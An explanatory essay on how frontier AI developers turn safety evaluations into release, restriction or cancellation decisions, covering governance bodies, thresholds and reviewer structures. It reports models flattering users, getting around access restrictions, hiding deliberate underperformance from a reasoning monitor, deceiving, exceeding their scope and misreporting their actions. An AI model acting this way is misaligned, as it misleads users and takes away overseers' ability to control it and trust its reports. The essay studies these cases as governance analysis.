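Under the framework Microsoft published in February 2025 for its most capable models, staff assess a model before and after adding safeguards and recommend whether to deploy it. The executives responsible for the company's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft has a separate process for uses of AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Teams must notify its Office of Responsible AI of these "sensitive uses" and go through additional governance steps, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A product built on an approved model may therefore still need further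 review.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, research and product teams reviewed a model's residual risk, with help from specialists in other fields where necessary. A leadership team then approved the model, asked for more tests or required further safeguards. In 2025, xAI planned instead to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular risks. This makes it clear who is responsible for each risk, but someone still has to decide about the model as a whole. SpaceX has since acquired xAI, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported, so the parent company presumably now has final authority over xAI's releases.

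The table compares the five developers that have described how they get from a recommendation to a decision. It dates each set of rules because some developers have revised theirs.

| Developer and rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework and restructuring agreements | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive; Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board |
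| Anthropic, October 2024 | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two, by refusing to agree |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the response plan | An internal governance council | The council responsible for the case |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The same executives |
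| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other specialists | A leadership team | The same leadership team |

Of the rules in the table, only OpenAI's give a body outside management a specific power to stop a release. Boards of directors also have general powers over executives under company law, which the table leaves out.

### The Deployment Safety Board in practice

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a review body whose history shows how such rules can fail. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so a model could reach the public through either company. In 2023, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Models above agreed capability levels had to pass a review before their first release or use in another product. By then, the companies had applied this process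 to several models, including GPT-4.

#### GPT-4 and Bing in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the safety board rarely seemed to slow anything down. In the article, which the NZ Herald republished, he described Microsoft's 2022 test in India of a new version of its search engine, Bing. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval for the test. By his account, the board later learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

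Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed the story at the time, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft had given a similar explanation a year earlier. In February 2023 it said that Sydney, the chatbot in the Indian tests, was "based on earlier models" and that testing had begun in late 2020, Fortune (2023) reported. Fortune also described a complaint, posted by a user in India in November 2022, that Sydney had called the user "irrelevant and doomed". The magazine could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, so the start date of the tests does not establish which model Bing was using two years later.

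Two accounts from 2026 support Kokotajlo. The New Yorker, drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the joint board. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also testified about the episode in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself had not posed a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low.

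Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Campbell worked for OpenAI, while Microsoft ran the test. The New Yorker's report is the strongest of the three because it draws on internal documents. On balance, the published evidence favours the claim that Microsoft bypassed the board, but it does not include a technical record of the model Bing was running.

If the claim is true, the board had no practical way to stop Microsoft from making the model available to users, so its review depended on Microsoft choosing to submit the model. OpenAI could have made access conditional on the board's approval, for instance by withholding the weights until the review was complete, but that would have been difficult to do to its main investor.

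#### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The second dispute concerns a review inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition for the same lawsuit that Altman had once incorrectly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. AI Directory, a website that summarises AI news, adds that Murati checked this with Jason Kwon, another executive, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

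Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the broader accusation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer gave his opinion that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but his answer is not evidence that Altman did what Molo alleged.

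If Murati was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, her reported account contradicts the claim that the model did not go through review, but would still support the claim that Altman misdescribed the requirement. OpenAI answered the lawsuit in general by saying that Musk mainly wanted to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may explain why Musk sued, but it does not address Murati's sworn testimony.

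In Murati's version, the review took place because she doubted what she had heard and asked a colleague. A less suspicious executive, or one with less time before a launch, might have accepted the exemption. Companies can rely less on an executive's suspicion by requiring exemptions in writing and having the review body confirm them.

### Whether boards have used their powers

OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, the chief executive. The directors acted because they doubted his candour in general, not to stop a particular release. Natasha McCauley, a director who voted to dismiss him, later testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. She said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed.

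Altman returned within days, and McCauley left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. A board that considers blocking a release has a similar but smaller problem. It may have to rely on information from the executive it is about to overrule, and it still has to work with that executive afterwards.

The best public evidence of a board intervening in releases is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said the committee's requests for more information before the final review had also led to delays in many other cases. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the company had not resisted.

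Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has done more than receive briefings. However, the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. Kolter also described the committee as making requests, so it is unclear what would happen if the chief executive refused one. There is no public record of the committee ordering OpenAI to halt a release against the company's wishes. Such a conflict may never have arisen, since executives who know that the committee can stop a launch have good reason to agree to the delays it requests.

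## How test results become a decision to release, restrict or cancel

Turning a test score into a release decision requires judgement at every step, and the later steps require the most. Staff compare the score with a capability threshold, work out which safeguards the threshold calls for and judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Someone then accepts the residual risk. Many findings about bias and behaviour never go through this process because there is no threshold for them.

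### From a score to a threshold

Safety frameworks describe thresholds in words, but most tests produce numbers. OpenAI therefore sets an "indicative threshold" for many of its tests, a score that it treats as a sign that a model may have the ability being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from biology. The company assumes that a novice who wants to create a known biological threat mainly lacks laboratory skill, so it tested whether Astra could find and fix mistakes in laboratory work. It set the threshold for the virology test at roughly the score that only one in five virologists exceeds.

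| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Repairing published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This put Astra above the threshold on the last test in the table. Astra also exceeded the threshold on a fourth test, bringing its total to three of four, and OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology as a precaution. The company added that two of the three tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion.

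The thresholds are partly a matter of opinion. For a test of whether a model can predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, OpenAI set the threshold after comparing simple statistical predictions, discussing the matter internally and surveying 14 outside experts, an approach it called preliminary. A score below a threshold is weaker evidence than a score above it, since better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that the testers missed.

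### Judging the safeguards and accepting the rest

Once a model has crossed a threshold, reviewers assess its safeguards. OpenAI's framework gives no number for when those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch called the standard "super vague" and objected that nobody could tell how much assurance would satisfy it.

How many attacks get past two safeguards depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Without its outer safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cybersecurity prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, so 8.5 per cent succeeded. Suppose a separate classifier stops 95 per cent of harmful requests. If the two safeguards fail independently, about 0.4 per cent of the attacks get past both (5 per cent of 8.5 per cent). If the prompts that get past the model also tend to get past the classifier, the figure could be several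 times higher. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but reviewers still have to estimate how well this works.

Developers then have to decide whether the remaining failures are tolerable. A failure rate of 0.4 per cent may be fine for rude jokes but far too high for instructions that could start an epidemic. That decision also depends on how many people will try, how often they can try again, and whether one success is enough to cause harm. Laboratory tests give little information about these factors. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated person formally accepts the remaining risk.

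A fixed number would not remove the difficulty, because nobody can yet calculate the probability that a model will contribute to a major cyberattack, and a developer that published one might only be hiding its guesses. But under a standard as loose as "sufficiently", outsiders can hardly ever show that a company has broken its own rule. A developer could reduce this problem by stating before the tests which results would lead it to refuse a release.

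### Findings without a threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework has "tracked" categories for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts less understood dangers into research categories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These dangers include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test, and the bypassing of safety mechanisms. OpenAI was still developing ways to measure them. The 2023 version also had a persuasion category, with a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act against their beliefs. OpenAI later removed the category because it decided that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing.

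For most other findings, developers compare a new model with the previous one. Astra's system card does this for hateful content, self-harm, advice to teenagers and many other subjects, and reports that Astra generally did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better. Astra did slightly worse at handling hateful requests that included images, but OpenAI noted that the difference was not statistically significant.

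This method can show that a model has got worse, but not that it is good enough. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, scores job applications two points lower when they carry names common in one ethnic group. Its predecessor scored them three points lower. Heron has improved, but a two-point difference could still prevent many people from getting an interview. The developer has no rule for deciding at what difference it must stop the release, or which safeguard would make the difference acceptable.

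### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Having no threshold led OpenAI to release a flawed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and described what had gone wrong in a public review in May.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The review uses "we" throughout and names no individual who approved the launch.

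The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional training signal, and it concluded that these ratings had probably weakened the check on flattery. Because people often enjoy being agreed with, a trial that measures whether users like a model can share the bias that the training introduced. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence independent of that bias.

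OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat deception, unreliability, false statements and personality problems as reasons to block one. These problems could block a launch even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' opinions, and even if trials with users went well. OpenAI also planned to test for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight, and add an optional early phase in which volunteers could comment on a model. The new rules gave testers' objections a formal place in the decision but did not set a threshold.

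### Claude Mythos Preview: restriction, then release with safeguards

OpenAI could undo the flattery within days by restoring the earlier version. In April 2026, Anthropic had to consider a less reversible danger when it found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better than earlier models at breaking into software. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

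Restricted release suits a model that can find security flaws, because attackers and defenders both need that skill. A company can repair a flaw it finds in its product, but a criminal who finds it first can exploit it. Withholding the model helps neither side, and releasing it to everyone gives both access at the same time. Giving it to defenders first lets them start repairs before attackers have it. This advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere, and it is wasted if defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them.

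The evidence for the restriction was good but incomplete. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear that the model made flaws easier to find in practice. Exploitation turns a flaw into an attack, so these findings support Anthropic's caution more than they undermine it.

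On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The dangerous ability was still there two months later, so the decision to release it depended on confidence in the safeguards. The public does not know who at Anthropic made either decision.

Anthropic again separated general from restricted access in its next generation of models. On 1 September it released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to organisations it had chosen, as the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for Astra within a few hours of Anthropic's launch.

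### GPT-6 Astra: released at the Critical level

OpenAI gave its first warning about Astra on 7 August, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September the company had decided that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model on 3 September.

#### The evidence on hacking

A model that cannot plan a whole attack can still reach the Critical level if it finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but those flaws may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the given flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. Staff therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws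 that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, though the experts later found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

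Irregular, an outside security company, obtained more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. These results could have supported the lower rating, as could the argument that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI chose the higher rating, which placed more requirements on the company.

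#### The safeguards and the remaining risk

OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against harmful actions that Astra takes without anyone's permission. It relied on trained refusals, classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts to prevent misuse. Automated attacks during testing revealed new ways around these protections, which OpenAI then addressed. Four private organisations also tried to get around the protections, with more information than an ordinary attacker would have, and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass.

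OpenAI relied mainly on improvements in the model's own behaviour to prevent unauthorised actions. In one test, staff gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in more than half of the trials, and Astra in none. In another test, models encountered access restrictions and other warnings during everyday work. Astra still tried to get around them in 19 per cent of trials, down from 64 per cent for its predecessor.

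The second layer is a monitoring system that reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, and can stop a task. The system card describes several gaps. One of the interfaces deployers use has no such monitoring, and on another the system can flag some requests but cannot pause the work. Harm can also occur before the monitor intervenes.

Astra is also harder to monitor than the model before it. When testers told it to underperform and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the affected answers on one test, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch hidden underperformance reliably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had too little time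 to finish testing Astra as an agent and drew no conclusion about whether evasion would succeed in practice.

OpenAI accepted this loss mainly because it judged the model to be better behaved. But a model that can hide what it is doing in tests could also appear better behaved than it is. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from the number of warnings a model triggers in ordinary tasks. OpenAI partly conceded the point on 9 September, six days after the release, when it expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to stress that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliable behaviour elsewhere. The newsletter Transformer took the monitoring system as a sign that the company was worried about misbehaviour in real use.

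#### The verdict

Staff set out the case in an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on this report, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The system card does not name the individuals involved or reproduce the group's recommendation. A new round of attacks on the safeguards was still under way when the company announced on 1 September that the risk was sufficiently minimised.

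Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already replacing the framework it applied, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI had since introduced stricter monitoring and security, so Astra passed under stricter practices than the old ones. Still, the central test depended on how OpenAI interpreted the word "sufficiently", and it made that interpretation in the same weeks that it was rewriting the rules.

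OpenAI restricted the release in one respect, giving only a small group of testers the most advanced cybersecurity features at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) described this as a change in OpenAI's launch strategy. Wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a demonstration attack under the ordinary settings and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue.

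Anthropic had at first kept a whole model from the public, whereas OpenAI released its model but restricted some of its capabilities. OpenAI's arrangement benefits more people, but it depends on the barrier between public and vetted access. OpenAI plans for attackers who might get around the safeguards or take over a vetted user's account, so individual members of Daybreak Blue must turn on extra account security. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate users' harmless work.

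### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled for its behaviour

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. The model was due in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it was to power both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

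Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking for further instructions. Kanchwala adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. Jain spoke for the company, but the reports do not identify who made the final decision.

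Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks done without human help. The two failures are more serious in a model meant for such tasks. Someone who hands over a day's work and reads only the final report won't see the model open the wrong file, as a person checking every step would, and so depends on it to keep to the task and describe honestly what it did.

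OpenAI's framework sets no capability threshold for deception or overstepping, but the company could still have had two grounds in its own rules for stopping the release. Since 2025 it had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. It also requires good behaviour as one of the safeguards for a model with Astra's hacking ability. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable as its predecessor, which seems likely, worse behaviour would have weakened the argument that the risk was sufficiently minimised. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

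Comparison with the previous model is often a weak standard, but it was demanding here because GPT-6 Astra had done so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had finished GPT-6.1 Astra a few months earlier, the same results might have looked like progress.

OpenAI could still use the cancelled model internally. Jain told reporters that development has to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it".

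#### What outside experts made of it

Researchers welcomed the cancellation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies were willing to stop a release when safety tests fall short. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people were debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

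Their main reservation was that OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and applied the result itself. Barez wanted a way to find out how the company had reached its decision, and independent oversight so that such choices would not depend only on a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the cancellation a small step and asked governments to set enforceable limits.

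The carmaker comparison supports this reservation. Brakes have to meet public standards, and an outside inspector can test them. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation, and Baronchelli observed that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders may learn less about a cancelled model than about a released one, because developers normally publish a system card only with a release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI was strict with GPT-6.1 Astra or whether the model was so bad that any company would have stopped it.

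Barez also warned that if OpenAI trains a model until it passes the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the underlying tendency may survive and appear in situations the tests do not cover. He asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. For its next release decision, OpenAI would therefore need some tests that it had not used to fix the model.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

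On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved. This went further than OpenAI's decision to cancel one model because of its behaviour. Anthropic's pause is based on the safeguards around its models, and it applies to a whole group of them, including some the company may not have finished testing.

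The pause also marks a change in Anthropic's reasoning since Claude Fable 5. In June it trusted its filters enough to release that Mythos-class model to the public, but by late November it no longer trusted them for its next models. This could happen even if the filters had not become worse. Each failure is more dangerous with a more capable model, so a failure rate that was acceptable in June may be too high for later models.

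The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic can still offer a new model to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview. Everyone else must wait until the company judges its own filters to be good enough.

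## Separate review teams or reviewers inside research and product teams

When a company judges its own safeguards, as Anthropic does with its filters, it matters a lot where the reviewers work. A developer can put them in a separate team with its own manager or embed them among the researchers and engineers who build the model. Separate reviewers can refuse approval more easily, but embedded reviewers usually know the model better. A developer can also combine the two, and the mix may change when the company reorganises, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

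### The case for each arrangement

A reviewer in a separate team can recommend against releasing a model without harming her own project, while engineers who spent a year building it have more to lose. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often run the evaluations during its training. Because they have strong incentives to release quickly, they may play down a worrying result, perhaps without realising it. A separate team can check their work with a final round of tests, using prompts the engineers have never seen.

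Separate reviewers also notice risks that arise when projects are combined. Suppose one group gives Heron a long-term memory while another lets it send emails. Each group can reasonably call its own change small. A team that reviews both can see that an attacker who plants a false instruction in Heron's memory might keep it sending emails for weeks.

Embedded reviewers learn things that nobody writes in a report. They hear that a test score jumped overnight, or that someone dropped a test because it kept crashing, and they know whom to ask about it. They also join while the design can still change. If Heron's memory would store what users say about their health, a reviewer who sits with the engineers can suggest leaving that out before anyone writes the code. A separate team might not discover the problem until a month before launch. Embedded reviewers with the right skills can also make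 the change themselves.

Embedded reviewers are less independent because they share the team's deadline and often its manager. Someone who helped to design a safeguard will also find it harder to report that it doesn't work. Separate reviewers depend on the builders to tell them what is going on, and other employees may know little about the reviewers' work. In 2025 a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that details about safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it. This is one anonymous complaint, but it describes a likely weakness of specialised review, since engineers who don't know what their company has promised can't point out that it is about to break the promise.

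A developer can reduce these problems by embedding reviewers in the research team but having a safety manager decide their pay and promotion. It can also move them to a new team every year or so. Or it can divide the work between embedded staff, who improve the model during training, and a separate team, which judges the result. This uses each group when it is most useful, but it requires two sets of specialists, and few people have the necessary skills.

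Committees can also combine the two arrangements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group includes leaders from across the company, who know the work under review, but some of them may have a stake in it.

### What additional reviewers contribute

In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed how an organisation's structure affects the mistakes it makes in choosing projects. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve a project. A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects, and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

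The following illustrative numbers apply their model to release review and do not describe any real developer. Suppose 10 per cent of the models submitted for review are unsafe, and each reviewer passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Reviewers make their mistakes independently unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Rule for release | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
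|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve | 99.9% | 48.8% | 5.1% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 97.2% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Three reviewers, each with a veto | 72.9% | 0.8% | 0.12% |
| Three vetoes, but all rely on the same evidence and err together | 90% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Three vetoes, but an executive overrides a quarter of refusals at random | 79.7% | 25.6% | 3.4% |

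If three reviewers each have a veto, the probability that all of them approve an unsafe model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. The probability that they all approve a safe model also falls, to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent. The last column can be worked out from a hypothetical 1,000 models, 100 of them unsafe. A single reviewer approves 20 of the unsafe models and 810 of the safe ones, so 20 of the 830 approved models, or 2.4 per cent, are unsafe.

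Compared with a single reviewer, giving each of three reviewers a veto stops about 19 more unsafe models out of the 1,000, but also about 154 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model does more than about eight times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe one. A majority vote stops more unsafe models than a single reviewer and fewer safe ones. Replacing it with three vetoes is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model is more than about 23 times as harmful as wrongly stopping a safe one. A developer might therefore let a majority decide whether a chatbot is too rude, but give every reviewer a veto over whether it could help someone start an epidemic.

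If a product team can take a rejected model to a second reviewer, and then a third, until somebody agrees, then any one reviewer can approve a release. Few companies would adopt that rule on purpose, since it looks reckless, and nearly half of all unsafe models would get through under it. Asking for a new review is sensible after the team has repaired the model, but without any changes it mostly adds another chance of a mistaken approval.

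#### Shared evidence and overrides

Three reviewers with vetoes offer no more protection than one if they always make the same mistakes, as could happen if all three read the same test report and the test missed a dangerous ability. If they err together in a quarter of cases and independently in the rest, 5.6 per cent of unsafe models pass, seven times as many as with full independence. A developer that wants more protection from a third reviewer should therefore give that person different tests or sources of information, since another review of the same report adds very little.

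Overrides weaken review even more. Without them, three vetoes stop 99.2 per cent of unsafe models. An executive who overrides a quarter of refusals at random thereby releases 24.8 per cent of all unsafe models, and the system then passes more of them than a single reviewer whose refusals are final.

Real executives do not override reviewers at random. An executive with good judgement would mostly approve safe models that the reviewers had wrongly stopped, so the results would be better than those in the table. They could also be worse, because a company has the strongest reason to override a refusal when the model is unusually capable, and such a model may also be unusually dangerous.

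The same probability model can compare embedded and separate reviewers. Suppose an embedded reviewer's better knowledge raises her chance of passing a safe AI model to 0.95 and lowers her chance of passing an unsafe one to 0.1. If she and an ordinary separate reviewer each have a veto, and their errors are independent, they pass 85.5 per cent of safe models and 2 per cent of unsafe ones. The pair wrongly stops far fewer safe models than three ordinary reviewers with vetoes, and still catches nearly all the unsafe ones. This result assumes that the separate reviewer doesn't simply adopt the embedded reviewer's opinion, which is tempting when the embedded reviewer knows more.

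### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

OpenAI has repeatedly changed who leads its work on catastrophic risks. Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, moved to another job in mid-2024, and two senior executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over his responsibilities. Weng later left the company and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting. As a result, preparedness had no permanent head by the end of 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dylan Scandinaro later held the post.

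In May 2026, OpenAI still listed a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness as separate positions in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Either could propose changes to the framework.

#### Safety joins research

In July, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Wired first reported the memo, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Stan adds that OpenAI had already placed its safety organisation under a research lead once in the previous two years.

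There are good reasons to merge safety and research teams. A model picks up habits such as deception during training, and the people who run the training are best placed to remove them. A safety team may also find it easier to get computing time or have a training task changed if it reports to the same executive as the researchers.

But the same executive now has to weigh a safety finding against the research schedule it would delay. When two departments disagree, each can take its case to the chief executive. If both teams are in one department, their shared manager may settle the disagreement without anyone above hearing of it. The Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership, offers some protection, but only if it learns of the finding.

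#### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the newspaper reported that senior staff in other teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before it sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

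OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget corrected its article and wrote that, as it understood it, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's response to her article.

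The two accounts agree on much of the new structure. Different people are responsible for different kinds of risk, and OpenAI says they all report to the head of safety. Jain presumably reports to Glaese, since the safety teams do. The accounts differ on whether the specialists still form a team.

The answer matters less than what has happened to the work that connects the specialists' subjects. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, involved both hacking ability and a model acting outside its limits. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. That may be too strong, because Jain oversees all the specialists and the Safety Advisory Group can still compare their findings. But the head of safety systems has a wide range of duties, which under Heidecke included alignment, the design of reward systems and preparedness evaluations. A full-time head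 of preparedness could give catastrophic risks more attention and argue for work on them when it competed with other safety work.

OpenAI could show that the change was minor by publishing how many people work on preparedness, who combines their results and whether anyone has replaced Scandinaro. Its system cards describe the tests of individual models at length, but it says much less about the organisation that runs those tests.

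Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had also moved that team's seven employees to other groups and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". This is weaker evidence about release review than the changes to preparedness, because the team's task was to promote OpenAI's stated mission rather than to test models.

#### What the GPT-6.1 Astra decision says about the merger

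OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was close to launch, less than three months after moving its safety teams into its research organisation. Jain, who ran the safety teams under the new arrangement, publicly gave the company's reasons. The cancellation disproves the strongest version of the worry about the merger, that safety staff inside a research organisation could no longer get a release stopped.

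The cancellation is much weaker evidence that the merger improved safety review. OpenAI has not said who first objected or whether anyone argued for release. The old structure might have stopped the same model, perhaps sooner. One cancellation also doesn't show how often managers have rejected warnings about other models, because companies rarely announce that they have ignored their reviewers.

The case was also fairly easy because a model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. Even managers who cared only about sales had reasons to stop it. A harder test is a model that pleases customers but endangers other people. If OpenAI's safety staff can stop a reliable and popular model because it might help a few users attack a power grid, that will be much better evidence that the new structure works.

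### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies have long combined embedded and separate review in a scheme called the three lines of defence. It assigns responsibility for risk to three groups:

- The first line consists of the people who make and sell the product. They manage its risks as part of their ordinary work.
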